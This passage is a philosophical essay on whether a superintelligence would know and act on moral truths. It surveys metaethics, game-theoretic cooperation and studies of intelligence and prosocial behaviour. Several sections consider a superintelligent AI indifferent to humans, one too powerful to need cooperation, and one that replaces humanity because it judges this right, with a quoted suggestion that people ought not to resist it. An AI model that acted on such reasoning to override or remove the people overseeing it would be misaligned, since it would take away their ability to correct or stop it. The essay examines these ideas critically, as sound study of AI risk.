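Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Dung quotes the answers of the metaethicists, who study what morality is rather than which acts are right. Of these, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. Externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motivation to do it, got 44.80%, and internalism, which denies this, got 41.18%. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, the view that we can't know moral truths, which Dung says has only a minor role in current debates.

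The argument depends on both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

If moral truths are independent of us, then judging that lying is wrong means believing a fact, much as we believe that a bottle contains arsenic. Such beliefs don't usually motivate people by themselves. The belief about arsenic makes you put the bottle down only if you want to live. A realist can naturally say that the belief about lying likewise motivates you if you also want to do what is right. An internalist, who holds that moral judgement never comes without motivation, has to explain why. The simplest explanation is that the judgement partly consists of an attitude such as disapproval, but then it no longer looks like a report of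 an independent fact.

Some philosophers accept both views, usually because they reject Hume's claim that beliefs can't motivate without desires. But opinion has moved slightly against them. In PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41% of philosophers in general favor internalism and 39% favor externalism. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) compared similar departments in 2009 and 2020 and found that externalism had overtaken internalism. A survey can't establish which view is true, but it does show that this argument rests on an unusual combination of views.

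### Could it find the truths?

Premise 2 moves from "could know" to "would know". A superintelligence could presumably find out how many grains of sand there are on Boracay, but it would have no reason to unless that served some goal. This gap isn't a serious obstacle for a system trained on human writing, because the system encounters ethics in its training data whether or not it has a reason to seek it out.

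A more serious difficulty is that reasoning has to start somewhere. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution shaped our moral starting points by favouring whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (Crisp, 2025) describes two ways moral realists can respond. They can say that evolution had no tendency to lead us to the moral truth, but then most of our moral beliefs lack justification. Or they can say that it did, but then they have to explain how believing moral truths helped our ancestors survive. An AI that learned its morality from human text would have the same problem, because its starting points would come from ours.

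More intelligence might not lead an agent to moral truth. One system of ethics could count everyone's pain equally, while another counts only the pain of the agent's own group. A careful thinker could remove the contradictions from each and end up with two consistent systems that still disagree. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute between people who accept the same axioms, but in ethics people often disagree about the axioms themselves. An agent that starts from the wrong ones may reason perfectly and never reach the truth.

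Very able philosophers still disagree about which acts are right, and Crisp says that convergence "looks as distant now as it did a century ago". He thinks that a philosopher who knows that equally good philosophers disagree should suspend judgement. The disagreement is some evidence that intelligence doesn't lead people to moral truth, but not very strong evidence. Parfit thought that ethics without religion was still a young subject, and a superintelligence might succeed where a few generations of humans have not.

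### Would knowing make it care?

Many internalists accept only a weaker version of premise 3, which Dung calls conditional internalism. On this view, moral judgement motivates anyone who meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed man might judge that he ought to visit his sister in hospital and feel no motivation to go. Conditional internalists can say that he made a real moral judgement and that his depression explains why it didn't motivate him.

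The weaker version doesn't support the argument. If the condition is psychological normality, there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to meet it. If the condition is practical rationality, we need to know whether high intelligence guarantees the right kind, which is close to the question we started with.

Dung therefore grants strong internalism and argues that it doesn't help either. The standard objection to it is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well and isn't moved by it. A professor might, for example, write excellent papers on ethics and give her friends wise advice, but feel no inclination to follow it herself. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. They say she may be using "ought" in what the philosopher R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly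 "what other people call right", or she may not fully grasp the concept.

On this view, the professor fails to make moral judgements because she lacks the right motivation, not because of her intelligence. The same is true of machines. Strong internalism is compatible with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement when it spoke. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

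His reply seems right, and it shows that premise 2 lacks support if strong internalism is true. Strong internalism makes premise 3 true by definition, because it holds that sincere moral judgement requires motivation. But moral knowledge then requires motivation too, since you can't know that you ought to do something without judging that you ought to. So we can't infer that a superintelligence would have moral knowledge just because it is good at finding things out.

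Someone could answer that this still rules out some possible agents. Suppose that moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent that wanted to harm people on a large scale would have to predict how they would try to stop it. To predict them well, it would have to understand the morality that guides them, which would weaken its wish to harm them. If so, no agent could be both extremely good at dealing with humans and indifferent to their welfare.

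The rejoinder is weakest in its claim that predicting people requires the kind of moral understanding that motivates action. Knowing what people believe about morality is enough to predict them. An atheist who has studied Jewish dietary law, for example, can tell you which foods an observant family will refuse, and why, without feeling any obligation to refuse them. An agent could also plan a harm so quick or so well hidden that it didn't need to predict people's reactions in much detail. The rejoinder does show that self-motivating moral truths would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis if they existed. But it rules out only agents that fully understand moral truths and feel no motivation to act on them, and a dangerous agent could lack that understanding.

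### Morality as part of being an agent

Some philosophers argue, without relying on independent moral truths, that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality. On their view, an agent that thought clearly enough about its own choices would recognize this commitment.

Christine Korsgaard gives the best-known modern version in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). She thinks moral realism can't explain why anyone has to obey morality. If it is simply a fact that deception is wrong, we can still ask why that fact should bind someone who doesn't care about it. Following Immanuel Kant, she answers that morality's authority comes from the nature of rational agency.

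The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) illustrates Korsgaard's argument with Camille, who thinks of herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover. Because she values herself in these ways, she has obligations to her pupils, compatriots and friends. She can step back from each of these roles and ask whether to go on endorsing it. But she can't step back in the same way from being someone who chooses for reasons, because asking that question already involves choosing for reasons. Korsgaard argues that things have value for Camille because she chooses them, so she has to value her own capacity to choose. Consistency then requires her to value the same capacity in other people. A member of the Mafia may have a strong sense of who he is, but he can't justify what he does by principles that apply to everyone, so on Korsgaard's view he fails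 as a rational agent.

Critics have attacked two of these steps. First, something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. Hunger makes a meal worth having, but that doesn't make hunger worth having. Camille's capacity to choose might make her paintings valuable to her without having any value itself. Second, it is unclear why she has to value the same capacity in strangers. A thief could say that his choices matter to him and yours matter to you, and go on stealing without contradicting himself.

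Korsgaard replies to the first criticism that some principles are part of what it is to be an agent. Just as a building that can't shelter anyone isn't a house, something that doesn't govern itself by universal principles isn't fully an agent. In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent, since someone who fails Korsgaard's test could accept the result, call himself a "shmagent" instead, and carry on as before. His objection is much like Dung's point about moral judgement, because whether a machine meets the definition of an agent makes no difference to the people whose city it destroys.

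### An ideally coherent Caligula

Street agrees with Korsgaard that values come from agents and don't exist independently of them, but she denies that agency commits anyone to morality. Her counterexample is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who values maximising human suffering above all else. He has accurate beliefs, plans perfectly and has no conflicting values.

Asking this Caligula to apply his principles to everyone wouldn't change his aim. He could accept that everyone should try to cause as much suffering as possible, and that he should suffer too if it would increase the total. Street concludes that he would have reason to torture people, since an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with.

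Expected utility theory supports the same conclusion, since it allows a cruel agent to be as coherent as a kind one. More intelligence would only make a coherent Caligula better at causing pain. A Kantian has to show that Caligula's values contain a contradiction, and nobody has found one that persuades people who weren't already Kantians. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about practical reason, 19% favoured a Kantian view, 31% a Humean one and 39% an Aristotelian one.

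Street's view has a drawback too, since it means we can't tell Caligula he is making a mistake. James Lenman, who shares much of her approach, thinks the failure in such a case is political. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lenman rejects torture for fun based on what people could agree on when they deliberate together. That gives everyone else good reason to stop Caligula without giving him a reason to join the discussion.

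Street has since looked for an ethics that would apply to everyone. She suggests that every agent faces the problem of caring about things it can lose, and that an ethics of compassion might be the best or only solution. This solution involves identifying with pure awareness rather than with any particular person. It is unclear what this would mean for a machine that wasn't aware of anything.

### Is it irrational to ignore pain on Tuesdays?

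Another approach is to find aims that are irrational in themselves. The most famous candidate comes from Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If this man is irrational, at least one standard for goals doesn't depend on what the agent already wants, and moral standards might not either.

Street defends the man. She points out that the story is less clear than it looks. If his indifference disappears every Tuesday, he is more like two people in conflict, one of whom keeps arranging operations for the other. So she imagines Indy, who stays indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels pain that day but is detached from it, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. Indy is strange, but not obviously irrational.

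*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so he has an ordinary reason to schedule his pain then. To test him, we should offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering must feel as bad as it would on any other day, even if that means making him believe it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

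The reply is convincing about what most of us find irrational, but it doesn't show that intelligence would cure the man. He already knows that pain feels the same on Tuesdays, so he has no further fact to discover. If he is making a mistake, he is failing to respond properly to something he knows, and as Bostrom noted, that need not make him unintelligent.

The example also concerns only the man's own pain. To extend it to morality, we need a reason to think that ignoring a pain because it is someone else's is as arbitrary as ignoring it because it falls on a Tuesday.

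### The point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found two principles about equally convincing. The first is that each of us should pursue our own greatest good. The second, universal benevolence, is that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the universe". The two conflict whenever helping others would leave us worse off, and Sidgwick never found a way to decide between them. If he was right, a superintelligence could know every truth about what is rational and still choose to be selfish.

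Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolutionary theory supports impartiality. Evolution can easily explain why we favour ourselves and our families, whether or not we ought to. It can't so easily explain a belief that strangers matter as much as our own children, since parents who acted on it would have left fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we reach that belief by reason. Reason evolved because it was useful, but we can also use it to grasp truths that don't help us survive, such as those of advanced mathematics.

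Charles Darwin suggested that if we lived like bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered that this might cast doubt on our everyday moral rules but not on a principle as abstract as universal benevolence. A bee that could reason well enough might accept that principle too. On this view, we should expect rational beings to converge on impartiality, and a machine with no children and no evolved self-interest might reach it sooner than we did.

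Crisp objects that evolution favours a mixture of concern for ourselves and our relatives, not pure selfishness, so a pure egoist could also claim to have reached egoism by reason. He also suspects that the vast majority of rational people would say we owe more to our own children than to anyone else.

But Crisp now leans towards impartiality for a different reason. He compares the people of two imaginary planets. Those on the first are prepared to waste things of value for no reason, while those on the second give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves or to others. He finds the rationality of the first group more doubtful.

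*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) raises a more damaging objection. Universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, we also need evaluative beliefs, such as that suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and universal benevolence then gives us no guidance on how to act. We can keep that belief only by accepting that an evolutionary explanation isn't enough to discredit partiality.

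A utilitarian could answer that we believe suffering is bad because we feel it, not because of any theory. That may be a good answer for people, but it would be much worse for a machine that had never suffered, because the machine would have to rely on what we told it.

Anyone arguing for impartiality also has to explain why an agent that accepted it would act on it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, who developed their case in *The Point of View of the Universe*, maintain that there is an alternative to Hume's view of reason and action, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Without such an alternative, a machine could agree that everyone's good matters equally and still not act on that belief.

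### Cooperation for selfish reasons

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to avoid this problem by assuming as little as possible about what agents want. In a 1986 book, he argued that rational self-interest is a reason to be moral, at least in the sense of keeping agreements and treating partners fairly. If he is right, a smarter agent would behave better because it understood its own interests better.

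In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting is always the better move in a single round, so Gauthier suggested choosing a disposition instead of a move. A straightforward maximiser always defects, while a constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it believes to be another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else.

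If everyone's disposition is visible, constrained maximisers get 3 when they meet each other. A straightforward maximiser never gets more than 1, because nobody will cooperate with it. So a purely selfish agent should want to become a constrained maximiser, even if it will play only once with each partner.

People can't read each other perfectly, so Gauthier assumed that they do it better than chance. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers among the people you meet. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other cases both players defect and get 1. The expected payoffs are:

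Constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward: 1 + 4rq

Cooperation adds 2 to the payoff from mutual defection, and successful cheating adds 4. A constrained maximiser that gets fooled loses 1.

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 80% of the time (p = 0.8). If straightforward maximisers succeed in cheating them 20% of the time (q = 0.2), constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4, so honesty is the better strategy. If cheating succeeds 40% of the time, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and cheating is better. With this population, honesty is better only when p is more than two and a half times q.

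A common objection is that a disposition can be worth having even though the acts it produces are irrational. In one of Parfit's examples, an armed robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, and the robber sees that threats no longer work. It was rational to take the drug, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. Similarly, once your partner has committed to cooperating, defecting still gets you 5 instead of 3. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Functional decision theory supports a similar policy, while causal decision theory recommends defecting.

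Greater intelligence could help or hurt here. An agent better at judging its partners would raise p and avoid being fooled. But if an agent were better at deception, it would fool others more often, and by the formula it should then cheat.

### When the other side has nothing to offer

Gauthier's argument depends on each party having something to gain from the other's cooperation. This is roughly true of most adult humans, who are similar enough in strength that even the weakest can cause the strongest a lot of trouble. It may not be true of people and a superintelligence.

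In the usual game, the stronger party gets 1 when neither side cooperates. If it were strong enough to get 2 without cooperation, and the other payoffs stayed the same, cooperation would add only 1 to its payoff instead of 2, and being fooled would subtract 2 instead of 1. With half of its partners constrained, p at 80% and q at 20%, it would average 2.2 with a constrained disposition and 2.3 with a straightforward one. The constrained disposition would no longer be the better choice, even though everyone would be as easy to read as before.

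If a party can get 3 or more without cooperating (n ≥ 3), it gains nothing by cooperating. A party strong enough to take everything it wants by force might get 5, so cooperating would leave it 2 worse off, even with a partner it could read perfectly. A constrained maximiser wouldn't cooperate here either, because it is disposed to cooperate only when both sides would benefit.

Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't protect those who have nothing to offer, such as animals. He also argued that a fair bargain can't start from what one side has taken by force. But that rule binds only those who expect to gain from bargaining, so it gives weaker parties no protection when they most need it.

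Economists might point out that the weak usually have something to offer. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But she can't take his food and house instead. Most farmers stopped using horses when tractors became cheaper. A superintelligence might still cooperate with people while it depended on them, was unsure of its own strength, or wanted a good reputation with other powerful agents. These reasons to behave well become weaker as the agent becomes more powerful.

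### When the smarter agent is right and we hate the answer

Even if the optimists are right and a superintelligence discovers moral truths and acts on them, we might not like what it does. It could conclude that farming animals for food is a terrible crime and close every farm overnight. If universal benevolence is true and happiness is what matters, it could decide that the resources needed to keep one human alive would be better used to support a thousand happier artificial minds. Dung mentions in a footnote that a moral superintelligence might cause our extinction if that were morally good, in which case "we probably ought not to resist it".

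This agent could look the same from the outside as one with terrible goals, since a superintelligence that replaces us with happier minds and one that replaces us with paperclips both get rid of us. But if the first is right to replace us, then we object either because our moral beliefs are wrong or because we are putting our own interests before what is right. A slave owner in 1800 would have been horrified by a machine that freed his slaves, but his horror would not have been evidence that the machine was mistaken.

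Our horror is still some evidence that the machine is wrong. Suppose we start out 50% confident that it has found the right morality. We also see a 5% chance that the right morality contains a conclusion as repellent as this one, and a 50% chance that a mistaken machine would reach one. After hearing the conclusion, we should be about 9% confident that the machine is right (0.05 / 0.55). That is a good reason to distrust it, but not to be certain that it is wrong. Someone who thinks that our moral feelings are mostly left over from evolution should trust them less, though Kahane's objection limits how far they can take this without also doubting that suffering is bad.

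Knowing the source of the disagreement would help. If the machine's reason for closing the fish farms is its finding that fish suffer intensely, scientists can check that finding, and many people would change their minds if it were true. If we agree with the machine about every fact and still disagree about the farms, scientists have nothing left to check. The machine's arguments might persuade us, but a system that intelligent could probably also persuade us of things that are false.

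If Street is right, the question of who is correct may have no answer that holds for both sides. The machine's conclusion and our resistance to it would follow from different values, and neither side need have made an error. A realist has to say that one side is mistaken and that it could be us. Even people convinced that they were mistaken might not step aside, because externalism, if true, applies to humans as well as machines.

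Crisp's advice to suspend judgement is a reason to ask the machine to wait, particularly before it does anything irreversible. Waiting would prevent a catastrophe if the machine was wrong. If it was right, waiting would do harm, but most of the harm might fall on people other than those asking for the delay, as it did when slave owners asked for more time.

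## Are more intelligent people morally better?

On average, more intelligent people give to charity more often and commit fewer violent crimes than less intelligent people. The differences are moderate, though, and experiments suggest that intelligent people often cooperate because they see more clearly when cooperation benefits them. They are sometimes more selfish than other people when it doesn't.

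### Giving and voting

The largest study comes from Sweden, which used to test the intelligence of nearly all its young men when they enlisted for military service. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) matched the scores of 1.2 million people to official records of their later behaviour. They checked who had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, who had voted in the 2009 election to the European Parliament, and who owned an eco-friendly car.

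People who scored 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) higher were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own such a car, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025). These are relative increases. Turnout in the election was 45.5%, so a 31% increase would bring it to about 60%.

Intelligent people may give more simply because their families taught them to. To test this, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of twins. A twin who scored one standard deviation higher than the other on an intelligence test was 26% more likely to give, 11% more likely to vote and 13% more likely to own an eco-friendly car. Comparing twins reduced the link with giving by about a third and the link with voting by about two thirds, so upbringing and shared genes seem to explain those shares. They may explain less, because errors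 in the test scores also weaken the links between twins.

Higher incomes explain little of what remains. In the 2023 draft, education also explained little of it, but Erixson has since said that education plays an important role and that intelligence has an influence of its own.

It is harder to say whether this makes intelligent people morally better. A $20 gift is a good deed, but it doesn't show how someone treats their children or employees. People often vote for their own interests. Elinder and Erixson also discuss a theory that giving may be easier for intelligent people because they can more easily earn the money back. If so, giving more doesn't obviously make them more generous.

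The Swedish records at least show what people did, whereas many other studies rely on what people say about themselves. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.29 between 759 Chinese students' scores on an intelligence test and their scores on a questionnaire about helping. But the questionnaire asked how far students agreed with statements such as "I have supported family members when they are feeling down", which almost anyone would like to agree with.

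### Cooperating when the game goes on

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined the results of many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma that universities ran between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their college's average score on the SAT, an American college admissions test. But Jones compared colleges, not individual students, and colleges with high scores also differ in other ways, such as how wealthy their students are.

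Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students an intelligence test and divided them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group without telling them why. The students then played a repeated game in pairs, only within their own group. If both players cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another.

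Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. After about five games with different partners, their cooperation rates began to diverge. The high-scoring group's rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low-scoring group's stayed at about 40%.

The groups differed most in what they did after both players had cooperated. Someone who defects at that point gains 2 points immediately (50 instead of 48) but is likely to lose many more when the partner retaliates. Players in the low-scoring group defected at that point more often. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. The two groups did about equally well in games that offered no such temptation.

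The high scorers don't seem to have been kinder. The two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked them afterwards whether they had cooperated because it felt right. The high scorers were just better at keeping up an arrangement that benefited them.

They also cooperated much less when the chance of another round was only 50%. To see why, suppose you are choosing between two plans. You can always defect, or you can cooperate until your partner defects and then defect from that point on. These are the points you can expect:

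| | Partner cooperates until you defect | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **75% chance of another round: you cooperate first** | 192 | 87 |
| **75% chance of another round: you always defect** | 125 | 100 |
| **50% chance of another round: you cooperate first** | 96 | 37 |
| **50% chance of another round: you always defect** | 75 | 50 |

In the longer game, cooperating gains you 67 points with a cooperative partner and loses you 13 with a defector, so it is the better choice if you think your partner is more than 16% likely to cooperate. In the shorter game, you gain only 21 points or lose the same 13, so the chance has to be above 38%. Both groups had low rates of cooperation in the shorter game, apart from one session of high scorers.

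Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Why societies cooperate*, conclude that intelligence is the primary condition for a cooperative society, ahead of warm feelings and good norms. That is a broad conclusion to draw from students playing games for small sums for 45 minutes. But one result suggests that intelligent people can benefit those they deal with even when acting out of self-interest. When the researchers mixed high and low scorers on an intelligence test, the low scorers earned more than they did when playing only with each other, and the high scorers didn't take advantage of them.

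The link between intelligence and cooperation may depend on people not knowing how intelligent their partners are. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less intelligent.

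### When there is no next round

If intelligence makes people better at seeing when cooperation benefits them, more intelligent players should defect more often in a prisoner's dilemma with only one round. They did in several experiments, as Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) report in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, studied the same people in single-round and repeated games. They gave 162 Spanish students a reasoning test and measured their altruism by how much of €10 they would give to a stranger. Each student then played ten single-round games with changing partners, followed by three games of ten rounds each. Students with high reasoning scores cooperated less than others in the single-round games but more in the first ten-round game. By the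 end, experience had removed the difference, and all students cooperated at similarly high rates.

Reasoning ability also changed how altruism affected behaviour. It weakened the tendency of altruistic students to cooperate in the single-round games, but strengthened it in the first long game.

*In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi et al., 2014) looked for people who fit the economist's model of a purely selfish, rational person. In the study, 446 residents of wealthy Tokyo suburbs played several rounds of economic games. The 31 who kept all the money every time had high IQs and tended to think before they acted. Another 39 were almost as selfish, but they acted on impulse. PsyPost quotes the researchers as saying that the 31 also used longer-term strategies than the other participants, so they may well behave better towards people they expect to meet again.

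This doesn't mean that most intelligent people are selfish. Even if all 31 had been among the most intelligent quarter of the sample (about 111 of 446 people), nearly three quarters of that group would have shared at least some of their money.

Most, but not all, of these results fit the idea that intelligence helps people see when cooperating benefits them. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues describe an experiment by Stephen Burks and others with 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States. One driver chose whether to send money to another, who then chose how much to send back. The game had only one round, so a selfish person would have sent nothing back. Yet the more intelligent drivers returned more to partners who had trusted them, and less to partners who hadn't. They seem to have cared about fairness, or at least to have followed a rule of returning favours even when they gained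 nothing by it.

Repetition doesn't always make intelligent people cooperate either. In *Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, Mekvabishvili found that more intelligent players contributed less to the common pot over 20 rounds and expected others to contribute less. Punishing one free-rider by no longer contributing works badly in this game because it hurts the generous players too. The link between intelligence and lower contributions disappeared when some players started with more money than others, so it may not be very robust.

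### Does thinking make people selfish?

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. In one of their experiments, groups of four played a public goods game. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. The players who had to hurry contributed more.

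The *Registered replication report* (2017) combined 21 attempts to repeat this famous experiment, all with methods fixed in advance. Among players who kept to the time limits, those who hurried contributed 10.37 percentage points more than those who waited, compared with 15.31 in the original. But many players who were supposed to hurry took too long, and when the analysis included them, the difference was about zero.

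Leaving out slow players can make time pressure seem to increase generosity when it doesn't. Suppose half of players decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, the other half decide slowly and contribute 40%, and time pressure doesn't change how fast they decide or how much they give. In the group that has to hurry, the slow players miss the deadline, so if we leave them out, the average contribution is 60%. In the group that has to wait, everyone can comply, and the average is 50%. The hurried group therefore looks more generous by 10 percentage points, even though hurrying didn't change what anyone gave.

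Rand defended a revised version of the idea in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, which combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. In this version, we intuitively favour whatever usually benefits us in daily life, where we tend to meet the same people again. Reflection lets us notice when a situation is different, so it should reduce cooperation only when cooperating can't benefit us, and this is what Rand found. However, a 2020 analysis of 82 experiments by other researchers found a smaller effect, which depended entirely on six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion rather than reason. People given that instruction may guess that the experimenter wants them to be generous.

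So there is little good evidence that a few extra seconds of thought make people selfish. Even if they did, that would be an effect of time spent thinking rather than of intelligence, since people of any intelligence can decide quickly or slowly.

### Professional moralists

If thinking carefully about ethics improved people's conduct, professors of ethics should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested this in many small ways. At philosophy conferences, they counted how often people talked during lectures or left cups behind. They also looked up which professors had voted, and emailed them messages that seemed to come from students to see who would reply.

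Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 comparisons between ethicists and other philosophers. Ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time, and other philosophers 31.0%. In one comparison, ethicists replied to 62% of emails and other philosophers to 59%. Ethics books were about one and a half times as likely as other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries, though we don't know whether ethicists took them.

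In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

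Two teams have repeated the survey elsewhere. Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on the vast majority of issues, but the ethicists in their sample weren't generally stricter and were more lenient on some questions. On vegetarianism, however, ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat.

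Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, also found few differences between ethicists and other professors in mainland China, except on vegetarianism and paying academic fees. Only about 8% of the professors they contacted replied, and ethicists were roughly three times as likely to reply as the others, so the respondents may not be typical.

Both replications relied on professors' own accounts of their behaviour, which can be very inaccurate. According to the news site BioEdge, American professors who said they answered at least 98% of student emails answered only 64.3% of the ones that Schwitzgebel and Rust sent. Spam filters may have caught some of the emails, but probably not a third of them.

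Self-reports of charitable giving had a similar problem. In the American survey, 66% of ethicists said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity, compared with 42% of other philosophers. But when the researchers promised to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey, ethicists were no more likely to complete it. Among the other philosophers, 67% of those promised the donation completed the survey, compared with 59% of those who were not.

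Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see these results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. The results are much weaker evidence about intelligence, because the ethicists and their colleagues were all professors and presumably about equally intelligent. The studies compared people who differ in how much they have thought about ethics, and didn't test whether professors behave better than people with average IQs.

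They don't fully test moral reflection either. Someone can spend a career on whether moral facts exist without learning anything about how to treat students. And people already know that ignoring emails is rude, so more reflection adds little. By contrast, to accept the argument against eating meat, people have to condemn something they have always thought was fine. This might explain why vegetarianism was the exception in two of the three countries or regions.

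### Reasoning about whom to help

Reasoning may affect where people direct their help more than how much they give. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and 65 people who had donated an organ, usually a kidney, to a stranger. The effective altruists said they gave 15.6% of their income to charity and the organ donors 10.5%, compared with 3.7% among 176 members of the public.

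Effective altruists and organ donors had different strengths. Effective altruists did better than the public on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on problems that measure cognitive biases, but worse at recognising emotions in written statements. Organ donors felt more concern for others than the public did, and they did better on the bias problems but worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test. They were also more generous than the effective altruists when choosing between a larger sum for someone else and a smaller one for themselves.

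Law and colleagues found that, among both effective altruists and the public, people who scored higher on reasoning were more likely to choose effective charities over ineffective ones, as were people with more empathy. But reasoning had a weaker and sometimes negative link with general helpfulness. After controlling for empathy, better reasoners in both groups reported giving a smaller share of their income, and those who were effective altruists also reported volunteering less. The researchers suggest that reasoning may make people more aware of what else they could do with the money.

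This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Swedish finding that intelligent people are more likely to give. The Swedish study measured intelligence and recorded whether people gave at all, while Law and colleagues mostly measured thinking style and asked people how much they gave. Intelligent people could give more often even if careful reasoners give less of their income. Law and colleagues also can't determine whether reasoning leads people to choose effective charities, because effective altruists may have learned to reason this way from others in the movement.

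### Crime and psychopathy

Criminologists have long known that offenders have lower average IQs than other people. In 2016 Maria Ttofi and colleagues combined studies that had followed children into later life and found that more intelligent children were less likely to offend, even when their circumstances put them at high risk.

Poverty and bad parenting could both lower a child's test scores and lead the child into crime. In 2012 Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström examined this possibility with the same Swedish enlistment tests that Elinder and Erixson used. Among about 700,000 men, those with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. Between full brothers the link was about half as strong, so family background explains much of it but not all.

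Convictions are also an imperfect measure of crime. More intelligent criminals may be harder to catch, and well-educated ones may have the chance to commit fraud, which police often find harder to prove than assault. Intelligent people also tend to have more to lose from a prison sentence, and those with good salaries have less need to steal, so they may commit fewer crimes without being more honest.

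Psychopathy would be better evidence about character, since it includes a lack of remorse and of concern for others. In 2019, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined the available studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. More intelligent people are very slightly less psychopathic on average, but the two traits share only about half of 1% of their variation. Intelligence had a small positive correlation with the traits that psychopaths use to charm and manipulate people. A correlation as small as −0.07 gives little support to Railton's suggestion that moral and other learning depend on each other.

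### Did reason widen moral concern?

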